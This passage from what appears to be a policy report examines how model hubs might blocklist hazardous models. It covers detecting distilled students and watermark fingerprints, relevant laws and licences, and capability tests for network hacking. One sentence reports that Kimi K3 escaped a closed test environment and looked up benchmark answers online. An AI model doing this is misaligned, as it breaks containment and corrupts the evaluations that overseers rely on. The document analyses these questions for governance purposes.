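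Finally, the test is so sensitive that a positive result shows little about what the student learned. In one experiment, it ranked the true teacher first after the student had trained on only 32 answers. Under a strict rule, a model trained on 32 of L's answers to school mathematics problems would count as L's student, even though it would have gained almost nothing from L.

### A student trained from scratch

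In the fictional case, L's student started from random weights, so it has no earlier version that could already write. The random weights would be useless as a reference, because the student would have improved enormously over them on every candidate's text. If its developer had trained it on ordinary text before training it on L's answers, a copy saved between the two stages would work as a reference, but only the developer would have one.

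The tester could use an unrelated model as the reference instead. Rawat and colleagues had to do this for GPT-OSS, which has no suitable predecessor. They chose GPT-2, which they say is unlikely to be reliable. Even a close relative can be a poor choice. Some students were built on a Llama model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The method identified GPT-OSS as their teacher every time with the right reference, but never with the version of Llama from before the instruction training.

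Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, replace the earlier version with comparison models that they train. Some of these learn from the teacher's written reasoning, and the others learn only from reference answers to the same kind of problem. The suspect should predict the teacher's reasoning about as well as one group or the other does. With a Qwen teacher and suspects based on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, the test caught every distilled suspect at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. This is a single small experiment, and the comparison models have to resemble the suspect. If a student with L's abilities had started from random weights, the tester might have to train several large models from scratch to judge one upload.

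### Marks planted by the teacher's owner

The owner of a closed model can prepare for distillation by adding a statistical mark to everything the model writes. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older kind of watermark that divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens. A secret key and the last two tokens of the text determine the division, so it keeps changing and looks random to anyone without the key. In the paper's experiments, half of the tokens were green at each step.

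In the older scheme, the owner's server adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token before choosing the next token. In the river sentence, the teacher gives "banks" a probability of 0.7, "dam" 0.2 and "levee" 0.1. If only "dam" is green, adding 1 to its score raises its probability from 0.20 to about 0.40 and lowers that of "banks" to 0.52. Either word makes a normal sentence, but over thousands of tokens the text will contain clearly more green tokens than the half expected by chance.

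A fixed addition also favours green tokens that make no sense in the sentence, which harms the text without teaching the student much. Xu and colleagues use a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and change each token's score by an amount proportional to

q(v) · (g(v) − G)

where q(v) is the stand-in's probability for token v, g(v) is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and G is the total probability of all green tokens. This approximates how much training on that token would increase the student's preference for green ones. If the stand-in shares the teacher's probabilities in the river example, "dam" gets 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, "banks" gets 0.7 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.14 and "levee" gets −0.02. A green token with a probability of one in a million gets almost nothing. The owner multiplies all these values by a strength setting, which trades the quality of the text against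 the clarity of the mark.

A student that trains on enough of this text comes to favour slightly the tokens that were green after each pair of preceding tokens, and it does so in new text as well. To check a suspect, the owner uses the key to work out the green tokens in n different contexts and averages the probability that the suspect gives them. For a model that has never met the mark, the average should be close to 0.5. If the observed average is g, the chance of a result that high without any exposure is at most

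exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 contexts, an average of 0.52 gives a p-value of about 0.0003, while 0.51 gives 0.14, which is too high to count as evidence. If the suspect model returns only text, the owner can have it write one token in each context and count the green tokens.

This check doesn't require an earlier version of the student or a list of rival teachers, so it would suit a student trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues tested only students that started from existing models. A student trained only on marked text would presumably absorb the mark at least as well, but this has not been shown.

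The main trial of detection rates used primary-school mathematics and a teacher that was itself a 7-billion-weight student of R1. The researchers trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. When the students were of a different type from the stand-in and the test used only their text, the new mark exposed 55 of the 100 marked students with no false alarms, compared with 24 for the older mark.

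At that strength the teacher solved only 67 percent of the problems, compared with about 80 percent at a weaker setting, and two stronger settings cut this to around 60 and 40 percent. A company is unlikely to accept such a loss for all its customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the traffic that looks like attempted distillation, but the student's developer may then mix marked and unmarked answers, and the mark became fainter as the share of marked answers fell. Further training of the student can also weaken the mark.

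A later method detects more students at strict thresholds. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a trial of it on 1,200 students with 24 architectures and between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. At a threshold that allows one false alarm in 1,000, it detected 45 percent of them, compared with 1.3 percent for the older method. At a threshold that allows one false alarm in 20, it detected at least 96 percent of one type of student, whichever of four teachers the student had learned from.

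Marks of this kind would not help with L, because the owner's server adds them as it generates each word, and people who download an open-weight model run it on their own computers with their own software. An owner could instead train the mark into the weights before release. The forum post *How To Catch a Distilled Model* describes an attempt with one teacher and one student, both small Qwen models. The mark was clear when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, but it fell short of the experimenters' own threshold when the student learned from text. Either way, the owner has to add the mark before anyone distils the model, and a person who publishes a deliberately harmful model has no reason to do so.

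### Fingerprints that nobody planted

Image generators are the only kind of model with a shared list of hazardous files, and distillation can be easier to detect in them than in language models. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) assume that the investigator has the student's weights but can only send requests to the possible teachers. For image generators, they submit an empty prompt to the student and each possible teacher and compare the pictures. With 50 or more pictures, this identified the right teacher for all ten public students they tested. But three of the ten were made by a method that cuts blocks out of the teacher, so they probably also share weights with it.

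For image classifiers, Shi and colleagues first generated pictures that the student classifies with confidence. With 100 such pictures, they identified the right teacher out of four in nearly 90 percent of cases on a simple dataset, and out of three in 75 to 79 percent on a harder one. The method fails when the teacher's influence is weak. If the student's training gave less weight to matching the teacher than to matching the correct labels, its outputs could be as close to an unrelated model's as to the teacher's. They did not test language models, but name them as a next step.

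Li and colleagues look for patterns of computation that a mixture-of-experts model has inherited from its teacher. They record which of the model's sub-networks, or experts, handle which subjects and which tend to work together. If a model has no experts or is closed, they train a mixture-of-experts model to imitate it and examine the imitation. They tested the method on nine pairs of models, each with one model trained on R1's outputs and one that had no contact with R1. The method identified R1's student in eight pairs when it was applied to the models directly, and in all nine when it was applied to imitations of them. They report the first result as 94 percent because they average over four subject areas. The test involved only one teacher, and choosing between two models when exactly one is a student is much easier than judging a single upload.

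*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models using 250 unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each sentence, it records each model's 20 most probable next tokens, then measures how far two models' lists overlap. Wu and colleagues tested the method on five of R1's students, searching 33 candidates for the Qwen or Llama model that each had started from. The correct model ranked first for one student and second for the other four, behind close relatives such as a version of the same base that its developer had trained to follow instructions. The method therefore narrows a student's starting point to a group of related models, and Wu and colleagues recommend it for choosing which relationships to investigate further.

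These rankings identify the model that supplied the weights, but the teacher is much harder to detect. Wu and colleagues measured how often 13 models began an answer the same way as DeepSeek-V3, R1's predecessor. R1's students matched it in 77 to 85 percent of cases, but two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models matched it in 86 percent, and as a group the students did not stand out. A difference appeared only when the researchers compared one student with the Llama model it was built from. The student matched DeepSeek-V3 in 79 percent of cases and the Llama model in 69 percent. As in the work of Rawat and colleagues, the useful evidence was the change from an earlier version.

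### Two hundred students among 2 million models

Searching a whole hub for students of a listed model raises the same problem of false matches as Cisco's weight test, and true students would be very rare there. Suppose, for illustration, that a hub hosts 2 million models and 200 of them are students of L. A test with 95 percent sensitivity would find 190 of these. If it also flags 1 percent of the other 1,999,800 models, that adds 19,998 false alarms. Of the roughly 20,200 flagged models, fewer than one in 100 would be a student of L.

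| Students detected | False-alarm rate | Students found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 190 | 19,998 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 190 | 2,000 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 190 | 200 | 49% |
| 45% | 0.1% | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |

The last row uses the rates that *Watermark Basins* reports at its strict threshold. The false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.01 percent before about half the flags are correct. These figures are all for one listed teacher. Checking every upload against 50 listed teachers would produce up to 50 times as many false alarms.

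Measured rates for unmarked models are closer to the first row. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) choose 40 multiple-choice questions to which a model consistently gives wrong answers that other models rarely give, then check whether a suspect model gives the same wrong answers. Across 770 pairs of models, this test detected 87.8 percent of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions as well as distilled ones, so the rate for distillation alone could be lower. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the result as the only basis for attribution or enforcement.

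It is also hard to show that a test is good enough for the third row. To be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.01 percent, someone would have to run it on about 30,000 unrelated models without a single false alarm. Zhang and colleagues had 672 unrelated pairs, a large number for this field. Planted marks don't need such a trial, because the formula for the p-value limits false alarms. The owner can choose a threshold of 0.01 percent and accept that more students will escape detection.

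A flag is much more likely to be right when investigators have other reasons for suspicion. Suppose they use account records or a developer's own statements to narrow the search to 1,000 models, of which 100 are students. The test with 95 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false alarm rate would then flag 95 students and nine other models, so about 91 percent of the flags would be right. A hub could reasonably use such a test to check a suspicion, but not to scan its whole collection and remove every model flagged.

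### A model with no teacher

The group that rebuilt L never used L's answers, so a perfect test for distillation would show no link between L and the rebuilt model.

An imperfect test might still indicate a link, because models trained separately on similar data can behave alike, as Kuditipudi and colleagues also observed. Wu and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.48 between models of different sizes that were trained on the same data but shared no weights, compared with 0.39 between models and their own fine-tuned versions and 0.22 between unrelated models. The effect of shared data persisted when different organisations had trained the models with different tokenizers and architectures. If the group had used much the same data as L's laboratory, a hub that treated the resemblance as proof of copying would accuse the group falsely.

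A blocklist that covered L and all its students would leave the rebuild out, even if the tests for distillation never made a mistake.

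## How do laws and licences treat distilled and rebuilt models?

Most laws that deal with copies of AI models count a model as a version of another only if someone made it from the other's weights. A few laws and licences also cover a student model trained on the original's answers. The group that rebuilt L used neither L's weights nor its answers, so a law can cover the rebuilt model only because of that model's own size or abilities.

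None of these laws and licences requires a hub to keep a blocklist, but they are useful to anyone writing one because their drafters had to decide what counts as a version of a model. Two sets of drafters changed their texts on this point.

### New York's distillation clause

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of the largest models. Its text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using compute that cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

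The act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. A smaller model trained from random weights could therefore count as distilled, even if its developer had seen only the larger model's text output.

The definition excluded a student as large as its teacher, and might also have excluded one that had learned only one of the teacher's abilities. It did not mention reinforcement learning, so it did not cover a student whose developer used the teacher only to grade answers. The clause also excluded a student's own student, because the teacher itself had to pass the 10²⁶ threshold.

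The price threshold would have excluded most students of the kind researchers have tested. At $3 an hour for an H100, $5 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly enough to train a model of L's size from scratch. Fine-tuning costs far less. One pass through the training set for R1's students would cost about $4,500 for the largest student, if the set contained about 6.4 billion tokens, which is Epoch AI's estimate for R1 itself. The act counted only compute for the final training run, which seems to leave out what another company had spent on the student's base model.

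A developer might have had no duties even if its student model was above the threshold, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that trained only $6 million student models would have had to train 17 of them before the duties applied.

In March 2026, New York's governor signed a bill that repeals and replaces the first version of the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, as printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), has no distillation clause. It counts the computing used for a model's original training run and for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The total does not include the computing used to train a distilled model's teacher.

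| | First version | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the most duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Not forbidden, but the largest developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
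| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The replacement opens with ten findings about innovation, transparency, incident reports and catastrophic risks, but none explains why New York dropped the distillation clause. The state may have wanted to match California's SB 53, a 2025 law that defines a frontier model in almost the same way and has no distillation clause.

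The replacement also dropped some duties for the owners of teacher models. The first version required large developers to test whether someone could use their models to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. They also had to report unauthorised use that was evidence of increased risk. Such use could have included large-scale distillation through fake accounts. The replacement requires the largest developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but has no similar rule for outputs.

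The replacement covers fine-tuned copies of a frontier model, but it does not impose duties on everyone who makes them. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a frontier model, so a hobbyist who adds a little training to another company's model appears to have no duties. Neither version would have covered L or its student, since training L would take only about a thirtieth of the threshold.

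### How the European Union counts compute

The European Union's AI Act also relies on compute thresholds, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains what to count. Under the guidelines, a model is normally "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes a model is among the most advanced, and its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market, so a hub that merely hosts another company's upload is not the provider.

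The 10²⁵ threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute, and the annex to the guidelines sets out what belongs in that total. If a developer merges existing models or starts from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts (paragraph 121). If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not public, the compute used to generate it also counts, including for any answers the developer discarded (paragraph 120). But paragraph 122 lets developers leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". They can also leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

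Some legal summaries get this wrong. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) states that the original model's compute must be counted for distilled and compressed versions. That is right for a compressed copy, which inherits weights, and for a student built from some of its teacher's layers, but paragraph 122 provides the opposite for a student that learned only from its teacher's answers.

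The European Commission added the exclusion for teacher models late in the drafting. Its April consultation draft (European Commission, 2025) counted inherited weights and synthetic data, and did not list teacher models among its exclusions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting teacher models and interprets the draft as doing so. By July the Commission had explicitly excluded them, without giving a reason.

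Leaving out the parent's compute has sensible arguments behind it. If it counted, any small model trained on a few answers from a very large one would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, however little it had learned, and a developer who buys answers from a closed model usually cannot find out how much compute was used to train it. But the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the annex's general rule of counting all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. R1's students gained much of their mathematical ability from R1, and the compute used to train R1 helped make its answers worth copying.

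### One parent and five relatives

An example shows how much the exclusion matters. Suppose a company trains a model P, with 200 billion weights, on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × 200 billion × 18 trillion operations, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes that P is among the most advanced models.

Another company fine-tunes P on 1 billion tokens, which adds 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The fine-tuned model inherits P's weights and therefore P's total.

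A third company uses P to generate 1 trillion tokens of answers and keeps them private. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so this uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The company then trains a student with 30 billion weights on the answers, starting from random weights, which takes another 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The student's total is 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the threshold. If P's training counted, the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the threshold.

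| Model | What counts | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version of P | P's training and the fine-tuning | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Student built from some of P's layers | P's training, the private answers and the student's training | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Student from random weights, private answers | The answers and the student's training | 5.8 × 10²³ | No |
| Student from random weights, public answers | The student's training | 1.8 × 10²³ | No |
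| Rebuild with P's size and amount of data | The rebuild's training | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

A model can pass the threshold without anyone new taking on duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For P that is 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 6 trillion tokens of fine-tuning. The company that fine-tuned P used one six-thousandth of that, so the risk duties stay with P's original provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

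This rule suits ordinary fine-tuning but could miss a dangerous modification. DLA Piper has seen organisations materially change an open model's capabilities with modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines allow for this in principle, since they treat the fraction as an indication and the actual test as whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. A hobbyist who fine-tuned L to make it better at breaking into networks would be unlikely to know about this test, or to declare themselves a provider.

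Training the student took more than 10²³ FLOP, the level above which a model normally counts as general-purpose, so its developer is a provider. The developer must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it releases the student as free and open-source, it need not prepare the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and customers. The data summary could help the keeper of a blocklist if it revealed that most of the data came from P, because the keeper would then know which teacher to check for in a behavioural test.

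Of the five relatives, only the rebuild is certain to give its maker the full set of risk duties, even though it uses none of P's weights or answers, because the rebuilders did all the training themselves. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a later rebuild would take 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below the threshold.

For this reason, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission, advises against using compute to track a fixed level of capability. It recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time. A blocklist has a different purpose, because its entries concern fixed dangers.

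The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and their download page offered no revised version as of May 2026. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to a later update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes amendments that delay the rules for high-risk systems.

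The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, ask a provider to recall it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions fail. A recall could stop a provider from distributing P, but the Commission would have to deal separately with a company that trained a student on P's answers, because that company would be a different provider.

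### American rules that follow the weights

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from those models and from every "covered model derivative". The bill listed four kinds of derivative: unmodified copies, copies altered in ways other than fine-tuning, copies with a limited amount of fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. All four start with a copy of the original model, so a student model trained on the original's answers would not have counted as a derivative.

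Fine-tuning a model more heavily, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and costing more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model, and the fine-tuner would have been responsible for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A distilled student is a good example.

The US Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) required licences to export to many countries the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, but exempted published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before companies would have had to comply. The rule would have restricted exports of weights but left companies free to sell answers to foreign customers, who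 could have trained student models on those answers.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the resulting arrangements as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

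Of these measures, this came closest to a blocklist that names individual models. It could work quickly because Anthropic keeps its weights on servers it controls and could withdraw the models itself. The same order against L would leave every downloaded copy in use. Withdrawing a closed model also would not affect a student model that another company had already trained on its answers.

### A bill that follows outputs

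The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) directly targets distillation that extracts capabilities from closed American models. It would use sanctions, export controls and a public list of attackers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the bill unanimously by July 2026, but it had not become law, according to Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Supporters want the bill because they say existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak to deal with large, coordinated campaigns, and Maldonado agrees.

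Maldonado objects mainly that the bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, and many forbid conduct that poses little or no security risk. If Congress adopted the definition unchanged, a company could in effect widen a federal offence by changing its terms. Maldonado would instead define the prohibited conduct as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would cover the fake accounts and heavy traffic that worry American companies, but not a researcher who breaks a minor rule.

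The narrower definition would also miss some hazardous student models. A developer who uses an honest account and asks for a modest number of answers commits no fraud, and s1 shows that 1,000 examples can substantially raise a model's scores. Such small projects hardly matter to Congress, which is mainly trying to protect American companies and deny rivals an advantage. They do matter for a blocklist, because a small student with a dangerous ability counts as much as a large one.

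The proposed list of attackers would name organisations, not models. A hub could use it to narrow a search for distilled models, but the evidence for it might be poor. Maldonado expects the government to rely on AI company reports that nobody has independently checked, and wants it to publish a summary of the evidence for each name, even when sources stay secret. A listed organisation may also have released many models unrelated to the extraction.

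As drafted, the bill would not cover L's student, because L is an open-weight model. Maldonado supports that limit and would add explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing.

### What licences can reach

A model's licence can cover students that most laws leave out. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, whose definition of a derivative includes any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs so that it performs similarly. The definition specifically mentions distillation and training on synthetic data. Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on the licence's restrictions on use, which include a ban on exploiting or harming minors. As written, the licence covers more models than a lineage list would.

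DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which requires only that people who copy the software keep the copyright and licence notice with it. The licence does not restrict what people do with the model's answers, and DeepSeek expressly allows users to distil R1. According to the company's release notes, the licences of R1's own students derive from those of the Qwen and Llama models that supplied their weights, so neither the licences nor a weight test would lead a hub to R1.

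The owners of closed models use terms of service instead. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the models' answers to build competing models. This wording protects the companies' business and limits danger only incidentally. It would cover a harmless rival chatbot, but might not cover a distilled model that could break into networks if that model didn't compete with anything the company sold.

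In general, only the owner who granted a licence can enforce it, by suing or by asking a hub to take the model down. A regulator or someone harmed by the model usually has no right to sue for a breach. The owner of a closed model can also cancel a customer's account, which stops further distillation but doesn't remove the student model. In court, the owner has to prove that the student learned from its model, and the behavioural tests available so far would often leave that open to dispute.

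Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them. Someone who finds a collection of P's answers on a public website and trains on them may never have accepted P's terms. Copyright could in theory bind people who never accepted any terms, but whether it protects model weights at all is unsettled, and a claim to own everything a model writes would be even weaker. The group that rebuilt L never used it, so L's licence does not apply to them.

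Licences are least useful where a blocklist is most needed, because an anonymous developer who published a harmful model on purpose would not pursue people who distilled it, though a company that regrets releasing L might. Hubs can act without the owner because everyone who uploads a model has agreed to the hub's terms. Hugging Face's content policy, for instance, lets it remove a model whether its maker copied it, distilled it or trained it from scratch, provided Hugging Face can find out that the model breaks the rules.

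## What could a list defined by capability enforce?

Only a capability list could cover L's student and the rebuild without anyone having to trace where they came from. However, someone has to test each model, and the result depends on how they test it.

A capability list would also leave out models that learned from a dangerous teacher without gaining much of its dangerous ability. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, may be one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. If so, a hub would learn more about the danger by testing K3's abilities than by testing its origin.

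### The parts of an entry

An entry has to name a harm, a test for it, a threshold, an evaluator and a way to appeal. Suppose the harm is that a model can take over a small company's network by itself. One possible test is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a network of about 20 computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The evaluator could give each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and the entry could cover any model that completes the attack at least once.

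AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have run this test on K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI, averaged 11 steps. The entry would therefore cover K3 because of a single success, and apparently would not cover GLM-5.2.

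The test is easier than most real attacks. The simulated network has no defenders, a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through. The two institutes therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This test would not support an entry that named a broader harm, such as breaking into banks.

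### Why a low score proves little

A model that passes a hacking test has the ability, but a model may fail only because the evaluator didn't bring out its best performance. The effort to do this is called elicitation, and a score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more elicitation.

The number of attempts alone can change the verdict. A model that completes "The Last Ones" once in ten tries on average has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. The chance that it fails 30 times in a row is about 4 percent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt at about $46 for GLM-5.2, so ten attempts would cost about $460 and 30 would cost about $1,380.

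Instructions and settings also affect a model's scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.AI had supplied. CAISI also scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4, plus or minus 0.9, on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the joint report on K3 gives it 24 percent. AISI thinks it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Any of these small differences could move a model across a threshold.

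An evaluator can allow for this by setting the threshold somewhat below the level that it considers dangerous. It can also tamper with a model before measuring what it can do. Casper and colleagues recommend this because they find that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities in models that seemed fairly safe. Such a test would help with the defused version of L. If a little training restored its break-in ability, a hub would have good reason to block it. Otherwise, the safety team could keep its model in circulation.

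Scores can also be too high. In August, K3 escaped from a closed test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A model may also have seen a public test during training. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI wrote. Before listing a model, an evaluator would need to check that the model had solved the tasks rather than found or remembered the answers.

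### Kimi K3.1 Pro at two thresholds

In October 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro and published a rare comparison of a model's hacking ability with and without the relevant training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a much larger amount of further training. During this training, the company noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks.

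Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. To solve a task, a model must exploit the flaw well enough to run code of its choice within three attempts. The table shows which models a blocklist would include under each of two possible thresholds.

| Model | Tasks solved | Listed at 80%? | Listed at 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
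| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | No | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of 85 percent would reward Moonshot for removing the data, since the uncut version would be listed and the released model would not. At 80 percent, both would be listed. Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

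The test may be too small to support either decision. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 7, 17, 18 and 19. In that case, removing the data lowered K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks. One more success would have put the released model above 85 percent, and one fewer would have put it below 80. If the 21 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the released model would run from about 60 to 92 percent, which includes both thresholds.

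Using more tasks would reduce the margin of error. *ExploitGym*, a public test, has 898 tasks based on real flaws. A score of 81 percent on a test of that size would have a margin of about 2.6 points either way, so the model would be clearly below 85 percent but not clearly above 80. A blocklist could require a second test whenever the threshold falls within the margin.

Maier points out that outsiders cannot check Moonshot's comparison because the company used an internal test. The conflict of interest would be worse with a blocklist, because a developer that ran its own test would be deciding whether hubs could host its model.

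K3.1 Pro also shows how quickly a verdict can go out of date. K3 solved a third of the tasks, which would have put it far below either threshold. About three months later, a model that started from K3's weights solved 90.5 percent without the cuts. An evaluator who correctly cleared K3 in July would still have underestimated what someone could make from it.

A hub could test K3.1 Pro as a new upload. Only a few organisations could afford as much further training as Moonshot gave it, so it would be reasonable to measure how much a model's score rises after modest fine-tuning and leave room for that in the threshold. A hub cannot test a model that someone trains further in private and never uploads. Moonshot's figures do not show how much training would restore the ability the company removed.

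### Scientists, defenders and secret tests

Many people need the abilities that a hacking or biology test measures. *ExploitGym* calls exploiting software flaws "inherently dual-use", because defenders do it to find out which flaws are serious. CAISI's results show that defensive and malicious uses are hard to separate. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without such a purpose. A security company might set a model the same tasks to test its own products.

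Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital takes much longer to change its defences.

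Both arguments have some force, and which matters more probably depends on the ability. Finding a flaw helps the software's owner at least as much as it helps an attacker, provided the owner can fix it quickly. A model's ability to take over an entire network on its own is less useful to defenders in their everyday work. A list could therefore base its threshold on network takeover and exclude models that only find flaws. Cisco's Antares models, which search code for vulnerabilities, would then be less likely to be listed.

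WMDP-Bio, which O'Brien and colleagues used, tests knowledge that many medical researchers need. A high score shows that a model can answer many biology questions correctly, but not that it could guide someone through laboratory work. A list based on that score alone would probably include many useful scientific models.

A hub could restrict a listed model instead of deleting it, letting hospitals, laboratories and security companies keep using it after checking who they are. Hugging Face can already restrict who may download a model. However, any approved user could pass the files on.

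Publishing the test may also be dangerous. CAISI keeps its questions on sensitive biology private, along with 30 requests about offensive hacking. Secrecy avoids giving attackers a list of useful questions and stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it also means that a developer who disputes a result can't examine the questions. The evaluator could let an independent expert repeat the test in confidence, and could publish a score on a public test beside the private one. A large gap between the two scores would be a reason to re-examine the result.

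### A line that more models cross each year

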